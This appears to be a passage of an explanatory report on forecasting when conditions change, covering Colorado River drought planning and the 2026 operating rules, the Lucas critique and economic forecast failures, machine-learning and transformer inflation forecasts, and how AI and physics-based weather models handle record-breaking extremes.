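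The measures of failure included Lake Mead dropping below 1,000 feet above sea level and a "Lee Ferry deficit". The Compact requires the Upper Basin to let at least 75 million acre-feet pass Lee Ferry, the boundary between the basins, in every ten-year period, and a deficit occurs when less gets through. Groves and colleagues found that a deficit was likely if the long-term average flow fell below 13.8 million acre-feet and an eight-year drought averaged less than 11.2 million. Lake Mead was at risk of dropping below 1,000 feet under much milder conditions, with a long-term average below 15 million and an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million.

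The second finding is striking because 15 million is above the average of the whole gauge record. An ordinary drought could therefore endanger Mead even if the climate did not get worse and flows otherwise continued as they had in the twentieth century. Flows averaged 11.8 million from 2012 to 2021. The study identified the danger without putting a probability on it, but the states and the federal government did not cut water use enough to stop the reservoirs from falling.

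### Testing plans for after 2026

The federal government's 2007 rules for sharing shortages expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation based its analysis for the replacement rules on Robust Decision Making and related methods. It says that earlier forecasts based on probabilities failed to convey the real risks and contributed to the lack of protection against the drought.

It tested each plan against 400 sequences of future flows. No single way of generating them was clearly best, as Maven's Notebook's *A new lens on the Colorado River* (2025) explains, so the bureau combined several:

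- 36 sequences repeat the gauge record from 1988 to 2023, starting in different years.
- 64 take temperature and precipitation from climate models and calculate the resulting river flow.
- 100 combine measured flows with wet and dry patterns from tree rings, then add a drying trend based on how warming reduces runoff.
- 50 reshuffle the years of a severe drought from 1576 to 1600, known from tree rings.
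- 150 combine flows from older climate models with wet and dry patterns from tree rings.

The list includes a purely stationary model, models that start from physics, and mixtures of both. The bureau ran each sequence with three starting reservoir levels, which produced 1,200 futures for each plan.

A plan's robustness is the percentage of futures in which it meets a goal. One goal is to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. Ten feet below that level, Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate electricity and may be unable to release enough water downstream. The equivalent level for Lake Mead is 975 feet, 25 feet above the point at which Hoover Dam stops generating. The bureau also measured how much each plan would cut users' water, because a plan can always protect the reservoirs by delivering less.

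An algorithm then looked for the flow that best separated each plan's successes from its failures. The table gives the results for six plans. The percentages cover 2027 to 2039, and the cuts include assumed reductions for Mexico.

| Plan | Largest yearly cut, million acre-feet | Powell likely to fail if 2027–2036 flow averages this or less | Futures in which Powell stays above 3,500 feet | Futures in which Mead stays above 975 feet |
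|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 19.6 | 4% | 32% |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 11.9 | 19% | 62% |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 12.5 | 35% | 69% or 81% |
| Preferred | 3.6 | 10.1 | 58% | 72% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 9.3 | 81% | 74% |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 8.1 | 94% | 77% |

The two figures for Mead under the Supply Driven plan depend on how the Lower Basin divides the cuts. No Action would roughly restore the rules from before 2007, and Powell would be in danger even if the next decade were as wet as any since 1906. Keeping the current rules would do better, but Powell would still be likely to fail at an average flow of 12.1 million acre-feet, which was the average for 2016 to 2025.

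The bureau's preferred plan protects Lake Powell less well than two of the others, but it leaves users with smaller average shortages. No plan works well if the river becomes very dry. If the average flow fell below 10 million acre-feet a year, Lake Mead would be below 975 feet in about half of all months or more, even under the three most protective plans.

The Bureau of Reclamation considers its preferred plan reasonably unlikely to fail in the next ten years, since it would take flows about 15 per cent below those of the driest decade on record to defeat it. This argument is odd, because the Bureau rejects relying on the record in the same document. It also expects 2017 to 2026 to set a new low, so the margin is already shrinking.

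The bureau put a version of its model online, and by November 2025 users had created 356 strategies of their own. Some of this work helped shape the Maximum Operational Flexibility plan. The water researcher Brad Udall told Sentinel Colorado that a simple revision would make the Supply Driven plan perform much like the stronger plans: raising its largest cut from 2.1 million acre-feet to 3 or 4 million.

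### The rules in December 2026

The states failed to agree on a plan of their own, so the Interior Department adopted the preferred plan on 21 August 2026. Lakes Powell and Mead had both reached record lows in the preceding weeks, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). The plan sets limits for the next ten years, and the department will issue detailed rules within those limits about every two years. Because officials can respond as the river changes, the plan depends less on any one forecast than the Compact does.

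The Lower Basin must cut its water use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, to 6.25 million, in 2027 and 2028. National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* gives the reductions as 27.1 per cent for Arizona, 16.7 per cent for Nevada and 10 per cent for California. The three states must also conserve and store at least 700,000 acre-feet. The Upper Basin faces no compulsory cuts, only a voluntary target of up to 200,000 acre-feet a year. KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026) reports that the Upper Basin states say they already run short of water when there is less snow.

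Nevada sued three days after the decision. Heath's *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation* (2026) reports that the state could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet under the ten-year limits. Arizona asked to join the case in October, and the federal government must respond by 10 December. According to Cowboy State Daily's *AG* (2026), a lawyer for Wyoming told legislators that only the Supreme Court can properly settle disputes about the Compact itself. In early December an environmental group filed a second case, over threatened fish in the Grand Canyon. The new rules remain in effect for now, but a court could overturn them.

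Tom Romero, a law professor quoted in ABC15's *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*, suggests replacing the Compact's fixed amounts with percentages of the water available. If the negotiators had done this in 1922, their overestimate would have mattered much less. The Supply Driven plan applies a similar idea to Lake Powell, releasing 65 per cent of the average natural flow over the previous three years. Its results suggest that a percentage rule alone would not protect the reservoirs.

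### A worked regret table

Suppose a manager must promise a release of 15, 13 or 11 million acre-feet before knowing which of these amounts the river will supply that year. Each million acre-feet that the manager promises but cannot deliver counts as a loss of 3 units, because farms and cities have made plans that depend on it, while each million that is available but unused counts as a loss of 1. For simplicity, there is no reservoir to store the surplus.

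Regret is how much worse a decision turned out than the best decision in the same conditions. Here the best decision is always to promise exactly the flow, which has zero loss, so the regret equals the loss. For example, a promise of 15 in a year with a flow of 11 leaves a shortfall of 4 and a regret of 12.

| Release | Regret if flow is 15 | Regret if flow is 13 | Regret if flow is 11 | Largest regret | Average regret with history-based odds |
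|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 1.8 |
| 13 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2.2 |
| 11 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3.4 |

The last column assumes that the chances of the three flows are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, based on past years. The average regret for a release of 15 is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.8, the lowest of the three, so a manager who trusts the record should promise 15.

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the release whose largest regret is smallest, whatever the odds. That release is 11, because its regret never exceeds 4.

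If the historical odds are right, this cautious choice has an average regret of 3.4, compared with 1.8 for 15, and leaves 4 million acre-feet unused in eight years out of ten. But 15 has the lowest average regret only while the combined chance of the two lower flows is below 25 per cent. If those flows remain equally likely, 13 is best when their combined chance is between 25 and 50 per cent, and 11 is best above 50 per cent. The chance based on history is 20 per cent, so a fairly small change in the climate would be enough to make 15 the wrong choice.

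This calculation also lets the manager use uncertain odds, since they only need to know whether the chance of a low flow is likely to be above 25 or 50 per cent, not its exact value. More formal compromises include distributionally robust optimisation, which guards against the worst odds within a chosen range.

Reservoirs on the real river can store unused water, so caution wastes less than it does in the table, but it still has drawbacks. According to KTNV's *Arizona, California and Nevada would share cuts under federal proposal*, the maximum Lower Basin cut of 3 million acre-feet is enough water for more than 25 million people for a year, and water prices are expected to rise and the amount of farmland in production to fall. The table also adds everyone's losses together, while much of the argument between the states is about who should bear them.

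### Who chooses the futures?

An obvious objection to these methods is that the analyst still has to guess which futures to include. In the table, the choice of 11 depends entirely on the driest flow. Without it, the largest regrets are 6, 2 and 4, and minimax regret selects 13. If the manager could release any amount, the rule would select (15 + 3*m*)/4, where *m* is the driest flow on the list. This is 12 if the driest flow is 11, and 10.5 if it is 9. Lowering the driest flow by a million acre-feet therefore lowers the release by 750,000 acre-feet, however improbable that flow is.

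The Bureau of Reclamation counted successes instead of minimising regret, which makes the result less sensitive to one extreme future but more sensitive to the mix of futures tested. Before choosing the last 150 flow sequences, it removed 996 of the 5,600 candidates because they contained very high flows that it considered dubious. It then chose sequences based on how much they differed from the others, not how likely they were. Both choices are defensible, but they mean that the preferred plan's score of 58 per cent for Lake Powell is not its probability of success. Some experts worried that the draft's flow estimates did not allow for enough scarcity, according to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026).

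The flow thresholds partly answer the objection. Someone who thinks the bureau's futures are too dry or too wet can ignore the percentages and ask whether the river is likely to average less than 10.1 million acre-feet. But a different set of futures could change the thresholds, because the algorithm sets each one so that about 90 per cent of its predictions of success are correct across the futures it is given.

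Considering many futures is still usually better than choosing one without saying so. In 2007 two federal agencies concluded that government-backed terrorism insurance would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that a future Congress would give nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. Lempert and colleagues varied this compensation from 0 to 100 per cent of losses and found that the insurance saved money at almost any level above zero.

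Varying the flow does not test the reservoir model or the choice of plans, however. All 1,200 futures go through the same reservoir model, so a mistake in it would affect every one of them, much as neglecting the lithium-7 reaction would have spoiled any number of yield calculations for Castle Bravo. Analysts also choose which plans to test. The environmental group complains in its lawsuit that the bureau never seriously considered bypassing or decommissioning Glen Canyon Dam, according to La Nación's *Lawsuit challenges new Colorado River rules*. Running the six plans through more futures would not have shown whether either option was better.

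## Economic forecasts when policy changes how people behave

Unlike the Colorado's flow, inflation and unemployment depend partly on what people expect, and people revise their expectations when a government changes its policy. A pattern fitted to past behaviour can therefore fail because a government has started to rely on it. Economists responded by building models from principles about how people make choices, but those models have sometimes failed too.

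### The Phillips curve as a menu

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that, in almost a century of British data, wages had usually risen faster when unemployment was low. Economists soon drew similar curves relating unemployment to price inflation. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow presented an American version as a menu from which a government could choose lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation.

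The trade-off between inflation and unemployment broke down in the 1970s. Gupta and Imas recount in *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?* that rising oil prices increased both, and policymakers who stimulated the economy got "stagflation", high inflation together with high unemployment. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already argued that the trade-off could not last. According to Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), an economics blog essay, they reasoned that workers eventually adjust their expectations, and inflation then stops stimulating the economy. If prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheaper for firms, which hire more people. Once workers expect the higher inflation, they ask for wages that match it.

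A small model shows how this misleads someone who has only the past data. Suppose that

u = 6 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

where u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected, all in per cent. Unemployment is 6 per cent when inflation is what people expected. For many years inflation has varied randomly around 2 per cent, and everyone has expected 2. The data then lie exactly on the line

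u = 6 − 0.5(π − 2) = 7 − 0.5π

According to this line, a government can have 4 per cent unemployment if it accepts 6 per cent inflation. The table shows what happens if it tries this for three years and then gives up, assuming people now expect each year's inflation to match the previous year's.

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment on the fitted line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
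| 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The policy works for one year. To keep unemployment at 4 per cent, the government would have to push inflation 4 points above what people expect every year, to 6 per cent, then 10, then 14. Going back to 2 per cent inflation would mean a year of 8 per cent unemployment. If people had believed an announcement of the policy in advance, unemployment would not have fallen even in the first year.

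### Lucas's argument

The constant 7 in the fitted line is 6 + 0.5 × 2, so it includes the old expected inflation of 2 per cent. The slope also depends on policy. Suppose the central bank lets a fraction ρ of each year's deviation from its inflation target carry over into the next year, and people know this. They anticipate the part that carries over, so only the rest surprises them. A line fitted to many years of such data has a slope of −0.5(1 − ρ²). This is −0.5 when ρ = 0, as before, but −0.095 when ρ = 0.9. The line is then about a fifth as steep, even though a surprise of a given size has the same effect on unemployment.

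Robert Lucas made the general argument in 1976. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, set it out in roughly this form:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)

The first equation describes how the economy moves from one period to the next, where y stands for variables such as inflation and unemployment, x for policy instruments such as interest rates, and ε for random shocks. The second equation is the rule by which policymakers set x, and η stands for their random departures from it. Economists estimate the coefficients θ from past data. Lucas argued that θ depends on λ, the coefficients of the policy rule, because people who look ahead take the rule into account. Estimates of θ made under one rule may therefore be wrong under another. In the small model, ρ belongs to λ and the slope of the fitted line belongs to θ. The line gives only a correlation, but a government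 needs to know the effect of an intervention, which causal models are designed to estimate.

### Testing the cure

Lucas's remedy was to estimate "deep" parameters, which policy should not alter, such as how willing people are to postpone spending. The modeller then works out how people with those preferences would behave under each policy. The modeller usually assumes rational expectations, meaning that people make the best forecasts possible with the information they have.

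Estrella and Fuhrer pointed out that such a model can also break down when policy changes if it is wrong about people's aims, their constraints or how they form expectations. They compared three small models of the US economy. In the backward-looking model, inflation and output depended on their own past values and on past interest rates. In the two forward-looking models, inflation and output depended on what people expected them to be next. These two models came from earlier work that derived the equations from people's choices, and one of them also allowed shocks to persist from quarter to quarter.

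The test relied on a policy change in October 1979, when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, altered how it controlled interest rates under its new chairman, Paul Volcker. Estrella and Fuhrer fitted each model to data from 1966 to the third quarter of 1979, then used it to predict each quarter up to the end of 1997 from the preceding quarters. The output gap in the table is the difference between actual output and the most the economy can sustain.

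| Model | Correlation with actual inflation, before and after the change | Correlation with actual output gap, before and after | p-value for stable coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.80, 0.93 | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Forward-looking | −0.75, −0.90 | 0.25, 0.18 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Forward-looking, persistent shocks | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.18, 0.11 | 0.0015 |

The p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large between the two periods if the coefficients of the inflation and output equations had stayed the same. A small value is evidence that they changed. The models that economists had designed to stay valid after a change of policy did worse on this test than the one to which Lucas's criticism applied.

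However, the backward-looking model was not entirely stable. Its predictions of the output gap were off by a roughly constant amount after 1979, an error that does not affect a correlation. When Estrella and Fuhrer let the test search for the date of the break, the backward-looking model also failed, with a p-value of about 0.02. The evidence against the model with persistent shocks was also weaker than the table suggests, because correcting for the small sample raised its p-value to 0.11. The results are evidence against two particular accounts of how people behave, and a better account might have passed.

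The small model suggests why a backward-looking model can do well. If the economist had used last year's inflation in place of expected inflation, the prediction would have been right in every row of the table, because people formed their expectations the same way from year 1 onwards. But the economist could not have learned how they formed them from the calm years, when everyone expected 2 per cent.

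### Small policy changes and weak tests

In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) tested whether Lucas's argument matters much in practice. He simulated economies in which Lucas was right by construction, because people looked ahead and knew the central bank's rule. Each simulation ran for 120 quarters under one rule and 120 under another, with the rules based on published estimates of how the Federal Reserve had behaved before and after about 1980. He then fitted a backward-looking model to the results and applied the Chow test, which checks whether separate equations for the two halves fit much better than a single equation for the whole.

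Rudebusch set the test to give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. In 5,000 simulations of each case, it typically detected a change in only 6 per cent, and in no case in more than 16 per cent. The coefficients had changed, but so little that the fitted models predicted similar responses to shocks. They changed more in simulated economies that responded more strongly to interest rates. We would therefore expect to find stability in the real data even if Lucas was right, as long as past policy changes were modest.

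Rudebusch had to alter two of the early rules, in which the Federal Reserve was estimated to raise interest rates by only 0.81 or 0.86 points for each point of inflation. His model has no unique stable solution when the response is that weak, so he raised both figures to 1.1. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, kept the weak response and simulated the switch to a strong one. When interest rates rise by less than inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, and people's expectations of inflation can become self-fulfilling. Switching to the strong response made the simulated economy much less volatile, as the American economy was after the early 1980s.

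The calmer economy also made the fitted equations' errors smaller. The Chow test assumes that the errors are equally variable in both periods, and when they are not, it can miss real changes in the coefficients. Lubik and Surico corrected for this and found that the coefficients had shifted in both US data and their simulations. Their objection weakens the evidence that backward-looking models are stable, but it does not make the forward-looking models that Estrella and Fuhrer tested any more accurate.

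None of these tests can cover a policy that nobody has tried. Estrella and Fuhrer acknowledge that a model that stayed stable through past changes may still fail in a larger one.

### Hendry on shifts in averages

Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, gave a different explanation for bad forecasts. Most forecasting models contain an average to which each variable tends to return, and coefficients for how fast it returns and how it responds to other variables. Hendry argued that most forecast failures come from unexpected shifts in the averages. Changes in the coefficients do much less harm to forecasts and are hard to detect.

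Suppose that inflation has averaged 2 per cent, and that half of any deviation from this average remains in the next quarter. The average then jumps to 6 without warning. Leaving out random shocks, the next four quarters look like this:

| Quarter after the jump | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual inflation | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.75 |
| Fitted model's forecast | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Last quarter's inflation, repeated | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 |

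The fitted model's forecast is 2 points too low every quarter until someone re-estimates the model. A forecast that repeats the last figure uses no economics, but its error halves each quarter. In calm periods, its average squared error is one third higher than the model's, because it treats every random movement as if it would last.

Hendry reports a similar pattern in a study of forecasts for Norway. In forecasts over 12 quarters, the central bank's model did well and a method much like repeating the last figure did worst. When the researchers split the same period into three years and made a new forecast for each, the simple method came first most often, because starting again each year let it catch up after each shift.

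Hendry simulated an economy with two variables to show how other changes can go undetected. Halfway through, he reversed the sign of three of its four coefficients but kept the averages the same. Even a test that was given the date of the change detected it less than a quarter of the time. Yet many of the economy's responses to shocks had changed sign, so a policymaker relying on a model fitted to the whole period could have pushed the economy in the wrong direction.

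Hendry wanted to separate models for forecasting from models for policy. A central bank cannot use a forecast that repeats last quarter's inflation, even if it is accurate, to work out what would happen if it raised interest rates. A model can also miss a recession caused by a war and still correctly predict the effect of raising interest rates. Accurate forecasts are therefore poor evidence that a model will be useful for policy.

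Hendry also thought that sensible people would use quickly adapting rules themselves. Such rules need not change when policy does, so he considered Lucas's argument largely irrelevant in practice. This conclusion seems too strong. If a government raised inflation by 4 points every year, people who expected last year's rate would guess 4 points too low each time, and they would presumably notice. Hendry accepted that people might then change their rule.

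Past failures can also help with later forecasts. Hendry describes a model of British consumer spending that included a correction for changes in purchase tax. At first the correction only accounted for a failed forecast, but it later predicted the effects of introducing value added tax and of doubling it in 1979.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Forecasters faced a large shift in average inflation when economies reopened after the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) compares forecasts of US consumer price inflation for 2021. The statistical forecasts in the table use only data up to December 2020. The professional forecasters and the Federal Reserve's policymakers updated theirs during the year, and the policymakers forecast a slightly different price index.

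| Forecast | Average for 2021, per cent |
|---|---|
| Actual inflation | 6.93 |
| Professional forecasters | 3.89 |
| Federal Reserve policymakers | 3.83 |
| Simple model of past inflation, fitted to 1960–2020 | 3.52 |
| Average of five machine-learning methods | 3.00 |
| Model with coefficients that drift over time | 1.73 |
| The same simple model, fitted to 1973–1980 | 6.19 |

The machine-learning methods were given about 128 economic series but did worse than a model that used inflation alone. The model with drifting coefficients did worst because it had adapted to the falling prices of 2020. Quick adaptation helps only after a shift has begun to appear in the data, and this shift had not begun to appear by December 2020.

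Stevanović blames the choice of data more than the type of model. Inflation was low and steady in most years from 1960 to 2020, so a model fitted to the whole period treats the 1970s as an aberration. The simple model implies that inflation returns to a long-run average, which is about 3.5 per cent when the model is fitted to the whole period and about 8.3 per cent when it is fitted to 1973–1980. In Hendry's terms, the forecaster has to choose the right average in advance.

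The 1970s were chosen for comparison because supply chains were under extreme pressure, oil prices were recovering quickly and interest rates were low. Stevanović made forecasts from this comparison in May 2021, and 34 of the 56 time windows he later tried gave an average between 5.5 and 8.5 per cent. The method also came within half a point when he applied it to the surge of 1979. But we now know that the comparison worked in 2021, so a fairer test would include years when oil prices rose quickly and high inflation did not follow.

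Older Americans seem to have made a similar comparison. In February 2021 the median inflation forecast for the coming year was 4 per cent among people over 60, who had lived through the 1970s, and 3 per cent among those under 40. About half a percentage point of this gap existed before 2020.

A correct forecast could also have changed the outcome. Stevanović estimates that without the surge in demand during the last three quarters of 2021, peak inflation would have been about 2.5 percentage points lower. If the Federal Reserve had predicted 7 per cent inflation and raised interest rates early, its prediction might have turned out too high.

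According to the Economics Observatory, a website where economists explain current questions, the Bank of England seriously underestimated how much the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine would raise inflation. The site suggests the Bank relied too much on the idea that expectations were "anchored", meaning that people would go on expecting low inflation. Although this idea came from economic theory, the evidence for it was from calm years.

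The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to lead an independent review of its forecasting. The Bank's *Forecasting for Monetary Policy making and communication* (2024) lists 12 recommendations from the review. Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* quotes Bernanke's findings that the Bank's key model had "significant shortcomings" and that its systems were "complicated and unwieldy". However, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), a formal evaluation, found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors. Better systems might have helped, but other standard methods would also have missed the surge in inflation.

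### Machine learning before and after the pandemic

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) shows how much a method's ranking can depend on the years used to test it. The paper compares a forecast built from many economic series with one that uses only past inflation. From 2015 to 2019, the forecast using many series had larger errors at all 24 horizons. From 2020 to 2024, it did better at most horizons, and its errors were on average 27 per cent smaller at the longest six. Anyone choosing between the two in 2019 based on past performance would have picked the forecast that uses only past inflation, which then did worse at most horizons.

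Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, found that the advantage could also shift towards a simple model. He compared machine-learning methods and professional forecasters with a benchmark that predicts each variable from its own last four quarters. For US inflation one quarter ahead, nearly all of them did worse against this benchmark from 2021 to mid-2024 than they had from 2007 to 2019. The benchmark did unusually well because its data included the persistent inflation of the 1970s and because it started each forecast from the latest figures. Stevanović's simple model had to predict all of 2021 from December 2020, so it could not adjust as inflation rose.

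Only one method still beat the benchmark on inflation after 2021. It was a neural network with a version of the Phillips curve built in, using separate parts for long-run expectations, short-run expectations, the output gap and commodity prices. The result suggests that some economic structure helps a fitted model in new conditions. But Goulet Coulombe designed the network himself, and one winner out of 11 competitors over 14 quarters could be partly luck.

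Fitted models also mispredicted the effects of policy. In *LGB+* (2026), Goulet Coulombe tests a method that combines simple linear relationships with decision trees, which split the data into cases. Before the pandemic, its typical error in forecasting unemployment one quarter ahead was 33 per cent smaller than the benchmark's. After the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022, some of the method's linear relationships signalled a recession that did not happen. The method did correctly predict a slowdown in housebuilding.

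Central banks are also using machine learning to produce more than a single best forecast. Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026) describe a European Central Bank model that estimates how likely inflation is to be much higher or lower than the bank's staff expect.

### A transformer trained on simulated economies

Real economies provide few policy changes to learn from, so Gupta and Imas used simulations, which can provide any number, to test whether a transformer, the neural network design behind language models, could overcome Lucas's objection. They trained the transformer on simulated data from a New Keynesian model, a standard forward-looking model in which firms are slow to change prices, and tested it on settings of that model not used in training.

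The transformer's predictions of output, inflation and interest rates stayed close to the true values, though it underestimated the most extreme movements. When predicting the simulated data, a linear model of the kind that Lucas criticised had squared errors about ten times as large as the transformer's. Gupta and Imas also used the transformer to trace the effects of a single shock, such as an unexpected change in interest rates. It generally predicted the initial direction correctly and got the later size roughly right, but in between its predictions swung back and forth and sometimes had the wrong sign.

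That comparison was uneven, because the transformer received the settings of each simulated economy and the shocks that hit it. After readers pointed this out, Gupta and Imas ran a second test that gave the transformer only the outcomes. The transformer still clearly beat a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden conditions from observed data.

The exact policy settings in the test were new to the transformer, but the same equations had produced its training data, and Gupta and Imas claim success only for "nearby" changes. In Lucas's notation, a system trained on many values of λ can learn how θ depends on λ, just as someone with data from many countries could learn how the slope of the Phillips curve depends on ρ. The experiment shows that a fitted model can do this given enough examples. It does not test what happens if people start forming expectations in a new way, or if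 the New Keynesian model is wrong about them to begin with.

*Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) trained a transformer on a mix of actual economic records and millions of simulated histories. The researchers generated these histories with a theoretical model that they had fitted to real data. They then used the transformer to forecast data from outside its training period, up to 2025, and concluded that it had learned key features of how the economy behaves. The simulated histories provide far more examples than the few hundred quarters on record, but they all come from the same theory, so adding more of them cannot correct a mistake in that theory.

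## Forecasting record-breaking weather with AI and with physics

Weather allows a fairer comparison between principles and past data than economics does. The atmosphere does not react to forecasts as an economy can, and physics-based and fitted models now predict the weather for the same places and hours. Since 2022, fitted models, which most people call AI weather models, have overtaken physics-based ones on most average scores. Record-breaking weather is a harder test, and it matters more in a warming climate because it occurs much more often than it would in a stable one.

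### How each kind of model steps forward

A physics-based forecast begins with an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, meaning the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid. The computer uses the equations of motion and heat to calculate how fast each value is changing, moves every value forward by a short time, and repeats the calculation from the new state. In its simplest form, each step is

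x(t + Δt) = x(t) + F(x(t)) Δt

where x is the state of the atmosphere, Δt is the length of the step, and F is the rate of change that the equations give.

Suppose the wind blows at 10 metres per second and the air is 1 degree warmer for every 100 kilometres upwind. The wind carries air 36 kilometres in an hour, so this effect alone warms a fixed point by 0.36 degrees an hour. The calculation is the same on a 20-degree day and a 45-degree day, even if the place has never reached 45 degrees before.

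The leading physics-based model is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It has 137 vertical levels, and its grid points are about 9 kilometres apart horizontally. Many storm clouds are smaller than that, so the model approximates their combined effect with simplified formulas. These formulas can work well in most weather but less well in extremes, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies.

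An AI weather model replaces the equations with a neural network. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, write the step for one such model, FourCastNet, as

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ)

Here Δt is six hours, x contains 20 weather variables across the globe, and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. Training adjusts θ until M turns each past state into something close to the state six hours later. Applying M 20 times produces a five-day forecast. Once trained, such models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones.

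The past states come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather over recent decades. ECMWF made it by running an earlier version of its physics-based model and correcting the output with historical observations. The AI models are therefore trained on data that physical equations helped produce, although the models contain none of those equations.

GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, beat HRES on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures when it came out in 2023. Most of these measures average over the whole globe and every day of the test period, so rare events hardly affect them.

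### A quarter of a million records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested the models only on record-breaking values. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the period most of the AI models were trained on. Any value beyond these limits in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

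These numbers are large, but every cell had two readings a day, and only about one reading in 1,100 was a heat record. A single heatwave can also set records in many neighbouring cells, so there were far fewer separate events than records.

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi, a model from a team in Shanghai, predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). Huawei's Pangu-Weather did not, but all three AI models predicted wind better than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 followed the same pattern.

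The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather beat the old record. A model that could never forecast anything above the old record would behave like this, since its forecast would be at least 1 degree too low when the temperature beat the record by 1 degree, and at least 5 degrees too low when the margin was 5 degrees. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI models have a soft cap of this kind. HRES's errors for cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew, and it only mildly underestimated the largest heat and wind records.

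What counts as a record depends on the data used to check the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues first followed the usual practice, which is to judge the AI models against ERA5 and to judge HRES against its own starting states, known as HRES-fc0. They then judged every model against HRES-fc0, using versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to ECMWF's live data. HRES-fc0 contained 338,235 wind records, more than six times as many as ERA5, possibly because its finer grid captures stronger gusts. HRES still performed better than the AI models, even though GraphCast's additional training data, from 2016 to 2021, included the test year.

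*Beyond the record* (2026) found a similar mismatch for 2022. HRES-fc0 had 1.9 times as many months with heat records as ERA5, and seven times as many grid cells with a very large heat record. The paper attributes most of this to persistent differences between the two datasets, not to the weather of 2022. Some of the "records" in a test may therefore be ordinary weather as represented by a different model.

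### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on days when something extreme happened rewards forecasters who predict extremes too often. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose a town's record high for July is 40 degrees. On ten July mornings, the weather map looks exactly the same. The temperature reaches 34 degrees on nine of those days and 42 on the other. Each time, Anna forecasts the average, 34.8, and Boris forecasts 42.

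| | Anna | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast each day | 34.8 | 42 |
| Typical error over all ten days (root mean square) | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Error on the record day | 7.2 | 0 |
| Records forecast | 0 | 10 |
| Forecast records that happened | – | 1 |

Boris's forecasts look perfect if judged only on the record day, although they are useless as warnings. Anna's are the best possible for minimising squared error, which is what developers usually train single-forecast AI models to do. Such a model can therefore do badly on records even if it extrapolates well.

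The straight-line growth in the errors has a similar weakness as evidence. Suppose a well-calibrated forecast explains 90 per cent of the variation in temperature, and both forecasts and outcomes follow a normal distribution. The forecast will be 1 degree too low on average on days that turn out 10 degrees above average, and 2 degrees too low on days 20 degrees above. The shortfall grows in a straight line even when every temperature lies within the training data, though much more slowly than it would under a hard cap.

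Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the dilemma and made several checks. HRES's errors over all weather were about as large as the AI models', so it was not behaving like Boris. They also measured precision, the share of forecast records that happened, and recall, the share of actual records that a model forecast. Boris has perfect recall but a precision of only 10 per cent. To allow for models that were just too cautious, the researchers raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by various amounts and recorded the precision and recall each time. HRES had better precision than GraphCast at the same recall.

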